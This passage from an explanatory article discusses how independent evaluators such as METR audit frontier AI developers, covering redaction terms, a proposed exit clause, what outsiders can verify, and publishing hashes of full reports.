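METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered a detailed questionnaire and shared non-public information, and METR could publish without their approval. But the report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

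Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since promised outside reviewers ongoing access to the company. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Anthropic could still interpret "commercially sensitive" broadly. If METR found that a monitoring system missed half of all attacks, the company could argue that publishing the number would help competitors or attackers.

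Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control and say whether redactions affect their conclusions. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer stop publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but it would distort the public record. If ten developers had audits and the three with the worst results used the clause, readers would see seven reassuring reports and three bare announcements. Readers could reasonably treat the announcements as a bad sign if developers were always required to make them.

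### What an outsider can check

Even when the evidence stays secret, outsiders can check much of how the evaluators worked. A report can state who did the work, who paid for it, how long it took, what the evaluators asked for and what the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

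The findings are harder to check. If an evaluator reports that an unreleased version of a model answered 730 of 1,000 private chemistry questions correctly, outsiders can't see the questions or test that version. They can test the released version with their own questions, but the score might differ because their questions are harder or because the developer added safeguards. A developer's reaction provides some indirect evidence. Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's serious findings, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought they were wrong.

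A second auditor could repeat the work if the first had documented it and the developer granted access again. Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report and the public to receive a redacted one. If the auditor published a hash of the full report on the same day as the redacted one, a court that obtained the full report years later could confirm that nobody had changed it.
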